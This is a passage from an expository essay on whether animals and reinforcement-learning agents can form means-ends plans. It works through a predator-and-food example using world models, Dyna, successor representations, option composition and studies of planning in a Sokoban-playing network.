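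An experimenter could test whether apes and ravens are planning by changing the future they are supposedly preparing for. After the usual training, a raven would see the apparatus taken away for good and then be offered a choice between the stone and a small treat. If the raven had kept the stone in earlier tests because it expected to use it, it should take the treat on this first choice after the removal. In Lind's model, seeing the apparatus removed does not lower the value of picking up the stone, so the simulated raven would still prefer the stone until several choices had gone unrewarded.

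## What does a learned model of the world add?

Lind's simulated raven keeps choosing the stone after the apparatus is gone because its stored values don't record what the stone is for. A learner that knew what its actions led to could change its choice at once. In reinforcement learning, this knowledge is a world model, which here means two sets of estimates learned from experience. Transition probabilities, written P(s′|s,a), give the chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. Outcome values, written R(s,a), give the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that researchers also use the term more loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that a model only has to capture what matters for its purpose.

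### Looking ahead

Suppose the animal has learned from predators that they leave with probability 0.2 at each step, and from food that a meal is worth 10. If hiding carries no penalty, it can calculate that hiding for one step and then fleeing if the predator is still there is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. If it looks two steps ahead, it counts the cases where the predator stays as worth 1.8 instead of 0, so the value of hiding rises to 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.8), or about 3.1. Looking three steps ahead gives 4.0, and the value approaches 6.4 as the animal looks further ahead.

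How far ahead the animal must look depends on what else it could do. Looking one step ahead is enough to show that hiding is better than fleeing, which is worth 0. But in the earlier test, predators leave on two steps in five, each step of hiding subtracts 1, and a safe meal worth 4 is available elsewhere. Hiding until the predators leave is worth about 5.7, but an animal that looks one step ahead values it at only 2.6 and takes the safe meal. Looking two steps ahead raises the estimate to 4.004, barely more than the meal is worth. An animal with an accurate model could therefore fail this test just because it didn't look far enough ahead.

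A learned model may not predict what happens in a new scene. If the model is a table with one row for each complete situation, an animal that has never seen a predator beside food has an empty row for that situation, just as a Q-learner does. The animal needs a model that describes the predator and the food separately, so that it can combine "predators leave on one step in five" with "food stays where it is". Combining them assumes that neither affects the other. This assumption lets the animal plan the first time it sees the two together, but it is also the most likely source of error in the plan.

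### Training on imagined experience

Looking ahead takes time at the moment of choice, and an animal facing a predator may not have that time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's Dyna design does much of the computation at less urgent times. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues explain in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) that a Dyna learner stores values as a model-free learner does, but also updates them between real steps. It applies the ordinary update rule to imagined steps drawn from a learned model or to real steps replayed from memory.

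Replaying memories would not produce the waiting plan, because the animal has never hidden near food and seen the predator leave. With a suitable model, it could imagine this, provided it imagined food and a predator together before it encountered that combination. Its estimate for hiding would start at 0 and stay there while the imagined predator stayed. The first time it imagined the predator leaving, its estimate for hiding would rise above its estimate for fleeing. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for hiding would take about 25 imagined steps on average to get halfway to 6.4.

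If the animal started imagining only when it saw the predator beside the food, the outcome would depend on how much time it had. Russek and colleagues note that Dyna does no better than basic Q-learning when it has too little time to rehearse or meets a truly novel situation. An animal that hid out of fear might have enough time to form a plan. It would then keep hiding because of the plan, but an experimenter who recorded only whether it hid would miss the change.

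Dyna also separates planning from acting. While the learner rehearses, it represents hiding as leading to food, but when it acts, it may consult only the stored number. It is then acting on earlier planning, so if the food has since lost its value, it will keep hiding until it rehearses again.

### Storing what usually follows

The successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced, stores something between a value and a full model. For each situation s, the learner records how many visits to every other situation s′ it can expect from then on, counting later visits for less. It then multiplies each expected number of visits, M(s,s′), by the reward it has learned to expect there, w(s′), and adds up the results:

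V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) w(s′)

For an animal that always hides until the predator leaves, the expected discounted number of steps in hiding is 1/0.28, or about 3.57. The expected discounted number of times it reaches unguarded food is 0.18/0.28, or about 0.643. If food is worth 10 and each step carries a penalty of 1, the value of hiding is 6.43 − 3.57, or about 2.9, the same value that look-ahead gives. If a full stomach cuts the value of the food to 5, the total drops immediately to about −0.4. An animal that used this method would therefore pass the test in which it is fed beforehand, without looking ahead.

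The learner would fail the test in which it is taught elsewhere that the predator never leaves. The figure 0.643 summarizes a whole wait, and the learner can correct it only by going through such waits again. Until then, it would keep valuing hiding at 2.9, when the correct value is −10. Experiments have found that people also adjust better to changed rewards than to a changed order of events.

These calculations assume that the animal already has an entry for a predator beside food. On the first occasion it has none, so a basic successor representation fails, as the Q-learner does. If the animal, when full, had once hidden from a predator beside food and watched the predator leave, it would have a record of what follows hiding, and hunger would later make the unguarded food valuable. But that record depends on how the animal used to behave. If it had always fled from such scenes, it would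 expect almost no visits to unguarded food and would see no value in staying.

Russek and colleagues compared these designs in simulated mazes. Each learner explored a maze and then discovered a change, but only at the spot where it had occurred. They then tested whether the learner would choose the right route from the start on its next attempt. In one maze a reward appeared, in another a barrier blocked the usual route, and in a third a larger reward appeared somewhere the learner's habits led away from.

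| Design | New reward | Blocked route | Larger reward off the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values plus one step of look-ahead | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation recomputed from one-step predictions | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Dyna with too little rehearsal | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Dyna with enough rehearsal | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
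| Full look-ahead | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Dyna needed enough rehearsal to succeed, but changing other settings, such as the learning rate, never turned a failure into a success. The mazes were familiar, though, with only one thing changed. To wait out a predator for the first time, a learner must also piece together a scene it has never encountered. Full look-ahead can do this if its model has separable parts, and so can Dyna if it has imagined the scene often enough.

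### What rats know about their actions

In latent learning, an animal learns something but doesn't show it until it has a reason to. In the classic example, Tolman and Honzik's rats ran a maze efficiently after finding food there once. A basic Q-learner could not have done this, because a single meal would have raised only its value estimate for the last step before the food. But the successor representation passes a simulated version of the same task, so the rats could have succeeded without looking ahead. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* also cautions that animals may have special mechanisms for navigation, or may simply approach places they associate with food, and that neither would help them with other kinds of problem.

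In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. After the rats ate one of the foods, they were injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to make that food unpleasant to them. When the lever was available again but no longer produced food, rats pressed less if the food paired with nausea was the one they had worked for. Adams reported a year later that this effect depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been paired with nausea.

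*Goals and Habits in the Brain* sets two conditions for goal-directed action. The animal must know what its action leads to, and it must want that result at the time. The less practised rats in this experiment met both. They also combined two separately learned facts, that pressing brings this food and that this food makes them ill. The waiting animal has to make a similar combination, but to start a new action rather than give up an old one. A successor representation would have been enough for what the rats did, because only the value of the outcome changed.

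Another method, sensory preconditioning, tests whether animals combine two facts before either has led to an action. In *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*, mice and people first experience a sound followed by a picture, with no reward. On a later day, they learn that the picture predicts a reward. Finally, they hear the sound alone. A mouse that now looks for the reward has linked the sound to it through the picture, although the sound and the reward never occurred together. Russek and colleagues point out that tasks of this kind supply much of the evidence for model-based control in animals, and that the successor representation can solve them too.

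### A choice in two steps

In the best-known experiment on people, Daw, Gershman and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of learning at once, as they reported in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). They gave 17 people 201 trials, each with two choices. A person first chose symbol A or B. Symbol A led to a green screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money, and these chances changed slowly during the experiment.

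Suppose A leads to the blue screen 30% of the time and B leads to it 70% of the time. Someone chooses A, reaches the blue screen, and wins. Simple reinforcement makes them more likely to choose A again. But someone who uses a model should switch to B, because B is more likely to lead to the blue screen. If the win raises the value of the blue screen by 1, it raises the value of B by 0.7 and the value of A by only 0.3.

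The participants' choices showed both model-free and model-based learning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. The effect of winning appeared in 14 of the 17 people, and its dependence on the screen appeared in 10. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that combined the two kinds of value, and the median person gave 61 per cent of the weight to model-free values and 39 per cent to model-based ones. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, a region that most researchers had linked to model-free learning alone.

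Feher da Silva and Hare, in *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, dispute this interpretation. When they gave people more detailed instructions, model-free learning had little or no influence. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken model of the task can look as if they are combining model-based and model-free learning, and found that many participants did misunderstand the task. The 39 per cent figure may therefore depend as much on the instructions as on how people learn.

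A model-free learner can also be mistaken for one that uses a model. If it treats having last won on the blue screen as part of its current situation, ordinary reinforcement can teach it to choose B in that situation. People also had 201 trials with the same transitions, whichever method they used. The task shows that people can re-evaluate familiar choices by considering where they lead, but it doesn't show that they can combine facts from two different settings for the first time.

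### Is a habit the same as model-free learning?

Many researchers equate habits with model-free learning and goal-directed action with model-based control. On this view, Adams's well-practised rats had switched from model-based to model-free control. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that a habit may not involve values at all. An animal may tend to repeat what it has often done in a situation, whether or not the action ever brought a reward. Model-free and model-based learning would then both count as goal-directed, because both estimate future reward.

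In one of their simulations, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part of the learner soon prefers B. The habitual part keeps favouring A until the learner has chosen B many times, because it tracks only which actions the learner takes. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) develops this into a full model in which actions grow stronger simply because the learner has recently taken them.

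Evidence from the brain gives this proposal some support. According to Russek and colleagues, rats with damage to one part of the striatum no longer adjust their behaviour when a food loses its value, while rats with damage to a neighbouring part still adjust even after long training. Habit and goal-directed action therefore seem to depend on different circuits. But Miller and colleagues point out that model-free and model-based learning involve largely the same regions, mostly those needed for goal-directed action.

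Miller and colleagues also describe a proposal from Karl Friston's group that habits lack beliefs about things the animal can't see. In a simulated T-shaped maze, food is in the left or right arm, and a coloured cue at the bottom shows which. A learner without beliefs about the food's location picks an arm and is wrong half the time, while one that represents its own uncertainty goes to the cue first. After about 18 trials with the food on the same side, the second learner stops checking the cue and goes straight to the food. The difference matters to an animal hiding behind a rock, which can't see whether a predator has left and has to decide whether looking is worth the risk.

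Other findings favour the usual view. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, linked model-based learning in people to resistance to habits. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people's model-free scores on the two-step task were related to their results on a separate habit test, whether they had trained briefly or at length. But habits are hard to study in people, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce them. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, add that researchers have lacked a positive definition of habit and have identified habits by showing that an action no longer depends on its consequences.

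Even if Miller and colleagues are right, a model-free learner can't form the waiting plan, because it doesn't represent hiding as a way to get food. But their argument affects how to interpret a failed test. An animal that still hides after a large meal might be repeating what it always does near predators, so its behaviour is weak evidence of which values it has learned.

### Testing actions in the head

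Dennett classifies these learners differently, as creatures on the floors of a tower, where each floor has a new way to generate and test possibilities. Darwinian creatures, on the lowest floor, adapt only by natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also try actions and repeat the ones that work. Popperian creatures, on the next floor, test actions internally. Gregorian creatures, on the floor above that, use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have discovered.

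Godfrey-Smith keeps the lower floors but adds one between the first two, for "Humean" creatures that learn which events go together. In the survey he relies on, every animal known to learn from reward can also learn this way, while many animals seem able to learn only which events go together. Above the Skinnerian floor, he thinks the abilities no longer come in a single order, and an animal can have different combinations of them. Carnapian creatures learn abstract relations. For example, bees that have learned to choose the larger of two shapes also do so with new shapes. Pearlian creatures understand causes well enough to intervene, as the two-year-olds did with Taylor's puzzle box. Tolmanian creatures build maps, and mimetic creatures copy others.

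Godfrey-Smith also objects that Dennett sometimes makes it too easy to count as Popperian. Dennett counts fish because they use information about their surroundings to filter what they do. Godfrey-Smith replies that classical conditioning already does this, and that a real internal test requires the animal to assess the consequences of an action it hasn't performed. This seems right, because otherwise an animal that fled at the smell of a fox would count as having mentally tested staying and rejected it.

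By the stricter standard, look-ahead is Popperian, and so is Dyna while it rehearses. The successor representation is closer to a Tolmanian map, because it stores what usually follows without trying anything out. The waiting plan may not require a Pearlian grasp of causes. Unlike an animal that shakes a branch to bring down fruit, the hiding animal only has to predict an event that will happen anyway and know that hiding will keep it safe until then.

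### Does the plan come from reward?

There is a serious objection to treating such a plan as the product of reward history. Suppose p̂ is the animal's estimate of the chance that a predator leaves in the next step. It can learn this by correcting its prediction after each step:

p̂ ← p̂ + α(x − p̂)

where x is 1 if the predator left and 0 if it stayed. With p̂ at 0.5 and α at 0.1, one step on which the predator stays lowers the estimate to 0.45. No reward appears in this rule, so the animal could learn this, as in classical conditioning, without any sensitivity to reward. Russek and colleagues make a related point about the brain, that the error signal usually associated with dopamine is suited to learning long-run values and not to learning a model. So if the animal works out that it should wait, the crucial information came from prediction, and reward contributed only the values of food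 and capture.

The objection refutes the claim that this animal learns only from reward. Godfrey-Smith's history of learning also supports the objection, since he thinks prediction evolved before learning from reward. But reward could still have favoured the mechanism that uses the model and fixed what the animal wants. Reward also influences what the animal gets to observe. For example, an animal that has learned to run at the first sight of a predator will never find out how long predators stay.

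Reward might build a model without any separate training in prediction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a model, because an agent can keep consulting the world itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a limit to this in *General agents contain world models*. Any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, however it was trained, must have a policy from which someone could work out the transition probabilities of the agent's surroundings.

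### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and then acts. Goals can be sequences, such as reaching one situation and then another, or choices between sequences, and the depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's policy, then

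|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose the probability P that a predator leaves is 0.2, and δ is 0.1. For an agent that can handle goals of depth 10, the estimate of P could be off by 0.20, which is too much to tell whether predators ever leave. At depth 100 the error is at most 0.06, which is small enough to show that hiding is worthwhile when each step carries a penalty of 1, since P only has to be above 0.11.

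The proof recovers the probability from the agent's choices. For example, the agent could choose between aiming for predators to leave on at most k of its next 50 steps in hiding and aiming for them to leave on more than k. Its first move has to show which it chose. If P is 0.2, predators will probably leave on about 10 of those steps, so a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 3 and "at most k" when k is 20. Someone who doesn't know P can raise k until the agent's choice changes, then divide that k by 50 to estimate P.

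Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes its surroundings completely, that its choices involve no chance, and that there are finitely many situations and at least two actions. They also assume that the transition probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. Predators violate this last assumption, because a dead animal can't reach any other situation. A predator hidden behind a rock may also violate the assumption of complete observation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random, although for agents that choose partly at random the failure rate δ must be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

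The theorem doesn't cover agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach on its next step even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They tested their method in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But the agents learned from records of random behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that training by reward would produce the same result.

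The theorem answers part of the objection. The proof requires the agent to be good at only a small set of goals, and in principle it could have been rewarded for every one of them. Reward alone could then have put into its policy all the information required to work out a plan for a different goal. But the agent may not be able to use that information. It might, for example, just have a huge table that lists the best action for each goal in the proof. An outside observer could question the agent and calculate how often predators leave, but the agent couldn't work out what to do for a goal that wasn't in the table.

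Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Their theorem also applies only to agents that already succeed at many goals, so it can't show whether an animal with a modest reward history would succeed at a new one. An animal that could wait out predators but do little else might have no recoverable model. To find out whether a network trained by reward uses its model to plan, researchers have to change what it represents about the future and see whether its actions change.

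## Can skills learned for separate goals be joined into one course of action?

An animal that finds a predator beside food already knows how to hide and how to forage. It could arrive at the waiting plan by looking ahead one step at a time, but joining the two skills might be easier. Reinforcement learning has several methods for combining policies learned for different goals. Their ability to produce the waiting plan depends mainly on whether they can switch from one policy to another at the right moment.

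### Judging old policies by a new goal

One method relies on successor features, which are closely related to the successor representation. Instead of predicting visits to every situation, the learner predicts only the features that its reward depends on. For this animal, the features could be meals and captures. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, define the successor features of a policy π as

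ψ(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

where φ₀ counts the meals and captures on the next step, φ₁ counts those on the step after, and so on. E is the average over everything that could happen if the animal takes action a in situation s and then follows π. So ψ contains two numbers here, the expected discounted totals of meals and of captures.

The animal's goals are represented separately by a list of weights, w, with 10 for a meal and −100 for a capture. Multiplying each total in ψ by its weight and adding the results gives the action's value, ψ·w. The method assumes that reward is always a weighted sum of the features.

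A learner with several policies can then apply generalised policy improvement, a rule that André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017. In each situation, the learner calculates the value ψ·w of every action under every policy it knows, and takes the action with the highest value. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this extends ordinary policy improvement from a single policy to a set of policies. The resulting behaviour is at least as good in every situation as the best of the known policies, though it may not be the best possible.

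### Why waiting gains nothing under this rule

An animal that has never seen a predator beside food has no successor features for that scene, but suppose it has the correct ones anyway. It knows two policies. Under "forage" it always goes for the food, and under "hide" it stays in the refuge forever. As before, hiding carries no penalty unless one is stated.

| First step | Policy afterwards | Meals (discounted) | Captures (discounted) | Value |
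|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Either | 0.5 | 0.5 | −45 |
| Hide | Forage | 0.54 | 0.36 | −30.6 |
| Hide | Hide | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flee | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the animal hides for one step and then forages, there is a 0.2 probability that the predator has left and the animal eats, which is worth 10. Otherwise, it forages with the predator still there, which is worth −45. Hiding for one step and then foraging is therefore worth 0.9[0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−45)] = −30.6. Hiding for ever is worth 0, so the best value the animal can get by hiding is 0, the same as for fleeing. If each step in hiding carried a penalty of 1, hiding for ever would be worth −10, and the animal would flee.

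Without a penalty, the animal might happen to break the tie by hiding. If it does so at every step, it will wait until the predator leaves and then eat, because foraging is then worth 10. This behaviour is worth 6.4, which is consistent with the guaranteed minimum of 0. But the animal hid because nothing else looked better, not in order to eat. It could afterwards learn successor features for this behaviour, and the rule would then value waiting correctly, but only on later occasions.

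The rule fails because it values each policy as if the animal would follow it for ever, so it considers only hiding without ever eating or foraging without waiting for the predator to leave. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes generalised policy improvement as committing to a single policy for the rest of the episode. In practice, the animal applies the rule again at every step and can change policies. But its estimates ignore this, so the value it assigns to hiding now doesn't include being able to forage later.

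### Hiding until the predator leaves

The solution is to make "hide" an option, which in reinforcement learning is a policy with a condition for starting and a condition for stopping. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out this framework in 1999. The "hide" option could start when a predator is near, keep the animal in its refuge, and stop when the predator leaves. The animal would then switch to "forage".

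To value this sequence, the animal needs to know how much the delay reduces the value of the meal. On average, a reward that arrives when the predator leaves is worth about 0.643 of its full value, the same figure that a successor representation would store. Foraging is worth 10 once the predator has gone, so the whole sequence is worth 6.4, the same value that a full model gives.

The 0.643 is an example of what *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a first-occupancy representation, the expected discount when a policy first reaches a given situation. The animal could have learned this number while hiding from predators with no food around, and learned at another time, with no predators around, that foraging is worth 10. The product of the two numbers is the value of a course of action that the animal has never tried. If the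 animal hides because of that value, it has a means-ends plan. Like the animal that looks ahead, it has to assume that the food and the predator don't affect each other.

### Where the stopping condition comes from

The option has to end when the predator leaves, rather than after a fixed number of steps. If it always lasted five steps, the average length of a predator's stay, the predator would still be there about a third of the time, and the sequence would be worth −4.7. The best fixed length, 13 steps, gives only about 1.8.

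An animal might already have an option like this. When it hid from predators in the past, it presumably came out once they left, because it had no reason to stay hidden. It learned this stopping condition for safety, but the condition also happens to be met when the food becomes available. An animal that had learned to hide until nightfall could still be hiding when the food became available.

A learner can also build its own options. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) derives them automatically from a successor representation of the agent's own behaviour, whereas earlier work on combining options used handcrafted ones. Another approach is to consider every situation in which the animal could change policies and choose the best. Some theory supports considering only these situations. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching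 Policies* (2026) proves, for a class of problems with two sets of target situations, that an agent loses nothing by changing policy when it first enters either set.

Knowing when the condition will be met is a separate problem that experience with other predators may not solve. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) points out that combining policies through successor features assumes that the surroundings always work the same way and that there is only one decision-maker. A predator that has noticed its prey might decide to stay longer. The animal's figure of 0.643 would then be too high, even if it was correct for every predator the animal had met.

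### Playing chords

The option keyboard, a method from 2019, combines options by combining their goals. Each option has its own reward signal, which also determines when stopping is better than carrying on. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard*, compare single options to piano keys and combinations of them to chords. To combine options, the agent weights each option's signal, adds the weighted signals, and applies generalised policy improvement to the total. If one option is for walking and another for grasping, adding their signals favours doing both at once, while subtracting the grasping signal from the walking signal favours walking without grasping.

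A chord earns at least as much of the combined signal as any single option would. It blends its options, so in a given situation it may choose an action that none of them would have chosen, and alternating between them can't generally reproduce it. A chord of hiding and foraging might make the animal creep towards the food under cover, which could be useful but is different from waiting.

A separate learner, the player, produces sequences by choosing a new chord whenever the last one ends. Barreto and colleagues describe earlier uses of generalised policy improvement as playing one endless chord. But the player learns which chords to play by ordinary reinforcement, so on the first occasion it would play "hide" and then "forage" only by luck. Its chances would still be better than those of a learner that chooses afresh at every step, because a single choice would cover the whole wait. If it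 chose at random between going, fleeing and hiding until the predator leaves, it would succeed one time in three, compared with one in eleven for the step-by-step learner.

Barreto and colleagues tested the keyboard on a task in which an agent had to keep two nutrients within healthy limits by collecting three kinds of food. An agent that could combine its options did well even when the separate options were of little use. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to move in three directions and combined these skills to move in others, which helped it reach a target that kept changing place. On this task, the keyboard also did better than a method that adds the values of separate skills, which is how the learner that valued going at −40 worked. The researchers set the stopping conditions themselves in both tests. An option ended once the agent had eaten in the first test, and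 after the robot had moved for eight steps in the second.

### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, combine goals by logic. Their agent learns how good each action is for reaching every possible goal, not only the nearest one. For a task that requires A or B, it takes the higher of the two tasks' values for each goal, and for one that requires both, it takes the lower. For "not A", it adds the values for a task where every goal is desirable and a task where none is, then subtracts the values for A.

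These combinations are provably optimal without further learning, but only if every action has a predictable result and the tasks differ only in the rewards at their end points. An agent that has learned two suitable tasks can then solve 16 tasks. In one test, an agent learned to visit either of the top two rooms in a set of four, and separately to visit either of the two on the left. It could then go straight to the top left room when a task required a room that was both at the top and on the left. In a simple video game, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect blue squares.

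Nangue Tasse and colleagues distinguish combining skills logically from chaining them in time. An animal that wanted food and safety would aim for an end point that offers both, such as eating with no predator nearby. Logic would help it choose that end point but not find a new way of reaching it, because the animal would already have learned how to reach every end point from every situation. If it had to wait for a predator to leave before eating, for example, it would have learned to wait before it combined the two goals.

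The predator also leaves by chance, which breaks the condition that the result of every action is certain. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that their method still worked well in some tasks with chance events, but Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that it can fail. Suppose one path leads to berries or to nuts with equal probability, while another leads to berries 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to nothing. An animal that would be happy with either food should take the first path, which always leads to food. But if it has learned its chances for each food separately and rates each path by the higher of the two, the first path scores 0.5 and the second 0.7, so it takes the second.

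Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that the number of policies an agent needs can grow exponentially with the number of goals. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 sets of goals it might want, and in the worst case each requires a different action. When nothing happens by chance, two learned value functions are enough for all these sets. In their 16-goal experiments, combined policies were close to the best possible when moves rarely had unintended results, but fell further short as unintended results became more common.

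Skill Machines, a 2024 extension, does put skills in order. It can follow an instruction such as "deliver coffee to an office before picking up the mail", even if the agent has never done so. The sequence is new, but the instruction already gives the order of the tasks. The animal has no such instruction and has to discover that it should hide before eating.

### Changing policies at random moments

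*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) came closer to what the animal needs. Its agent considers following one policy for a while and then changing to another, with a fixed probability of changing at each step. It can calculate the value of such a sequence from models of where each policy leads, without trying the sequence. Generalised policy improvement then compares the sequences and produces a policy at least as good as any of them, provided the set also includes what remains of each sequence after a change.

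This method produces new sequences. In a grid of four rooms, Thakoor and colleagues gave an agent four policies, each of which moved in only one direction. By considering sequences of three policies, the agent found the best action in the vast majority of places. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to move in four directions, then gave it targets it had not seen. It reached about half of them with ordinary generalised policy improvement and nearly all with one change of policy.

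The predator case is harder because a change at the wrong moment can be fatal. Suppose the animal considers hiding and then foraging, with a probability α of changing at each step. The value of this sequence is

α[1.8/(0.1 + 0.9α) − 32.4]/(0.28 + 0.72α)

The 1.8 comes from meals after the predator has gone, and the 32.4 from going too early. If α is 1, the animal changes after one step and the value is −30.6, as before. If α is 0.1, the value is about −6.5. Smaller values of α bring the value closer to 0 but never above it, because the first term in the brackets can't exceed 18. No fixed rate makes waiting worthwhile, since the animal is as likely to come out while the predator is there as after it has gone. Thakoor and colleagues recognise that fixed rates limit what their method can express. The robot's targets stayed still, so changing direction a little early or late mattered little.

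### Newer methods

Farebrother and colleagues let each policy in a sequence have its own rate of change. When choosing what to do, their agents compare hundreds of possible sequences, carry out the beginning of the best one, and then plan again. They need no training on the particular task. On long tasks, their method gave a relative improvement of 89 per cent over generalised policy improvement and 201 per cent over planning single actions. In tasks where a robot arm had to move four cubes, one set of policies never succeeded alone but succeeded 76 per cent of the time with planning. But good planning can't always make up for poor skills. In the largest maze, three sets of policies that never succeeded alone reached the goal at most 3 per cent of the time with planning.

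The agents chose these new sequences for their expected results, which shows that agents can join old skills into plans on tasks much more complicated than waiting out a predator. But the rates of change still don't depend on the situation, and in the calculation above, waiting has a negative value whatever rate the animal uses. Farebrother and colleagues leave situation-dependent rates for future work.

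The option keyboard can instead change the weights from one situation to another. For example, the animal could temporarily give capture a weight of −10 instead of −100 while the predator is beside the food. Hiding for a step and then foraging would score 0.54 × 10 − 0.36 × 10 = 1.8, while going and fleeing would both score 0. The animal would keep hiding until the predator left and then eat. Treating capture as less serious than it is would make the animal wait, because the lower weight offsets the false assumption that it will forage on the next step whether or not the predator has gone.

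The animal would need to learn which weights to use. Earlier work on the keyboard also took its basic policies as given, and Alegre and colleagues add a method for constructing them. They prove that the method can find a set of policies and a rule for choosing weights that together solve every task whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. In their experiments it outperformed earlier methods, and its advantage grew with the number of features. Once trained, it can handle new goals immediately. But the animal is pursuing familiar goals in a new situation, so the guarantee helps only if the training covered scenes with a predator beside food.

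Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, provide the missing calculation. They prove an exact formula for the value of following one policy until the agent reaches a particular situation and then following another. In the predator case it becomes

value of waiting = H + D(F − H′)

where H is the value of hiding for ever, starting with the predator present, and H′ is the value of hiding for ever once it has gone. F is the value of foraging once it has gone, and D is the expected discount when it leaves. If hiding carries no penalty, this gives 0 + 0.643 × (10 − 0) = 6.4. If each step carries a penalty of 1, H and H′ are both −10, and the formula gives −10 + 0.643 × 20 = 2.9, again the correct value. An ordinary successor representation for each policy contains everything the formula needs.

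The animal can also use the formula to find the stopping condition, by comparing the values of changing policies in different situations. Changing while the predator is present would have a value of −45, compared with 6.4 after it has gone. The animal can therefore work out that it should wait for the predator to leave, as long as it represents the predator's presence and absence as different situations.

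Stojanovic and Proutiere tested a practical version on a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. Adding a policy that chose where to head next raised the robot's success rate from 70 to 87 per cent in a medium maze and from 37 to 66 per cent in a large one, though it stayed at 1 per cent in the largest. A network learns in advance which intermediate goals are best, so the robot doesn't make the comparison when it acts. This resembles Dyna, which also plans beforehand.

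In the practical version, Stojanovic and Proutiere also dropped the term containing H′ from the main experiments because they found it hard to estimate. This makes no difference to the animal if hiding carries no penalty. But with a penalty of 1 per step, the shortened formula gives waiting a value of −10 + 6.43, or about −3.6, and the animal would flee. They also leave chains of several policy changes for future work because errors could build up, but an animal that waits out a predator needs to change policies only once.

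## Do networks trained by reward come to plan?

The methods for joining skills all rely on calculations that their designers supplied. A network trained by model-free learning starts with neither such calculations nor a model for looking ahead. But if planning earns more reward than reacting to each scene, training might gradually build a planner inside the network. Researchers have looked for such planners in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

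### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network on such puzzles by model-free reinforcement learning. One design, known as DRC, did especially well. Its internal activity forms a grid that matches the squares of the board, and it processes this activity several times before each move. Trained networks solved more levels when given extra rounds of processing.

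A network that had only learned a good reaction to each board should gain little from extra time, so the improvement looked like planning. But the network might instead have been using complicated rules of thumb that take several rounds to apply. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a DRC network that had played 250 million steps of Sokoban on boards with four boxes and four targets. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. By this definition, the agent doesn't need a separate model of its surroundings, as long as it makes the predictions somehow.

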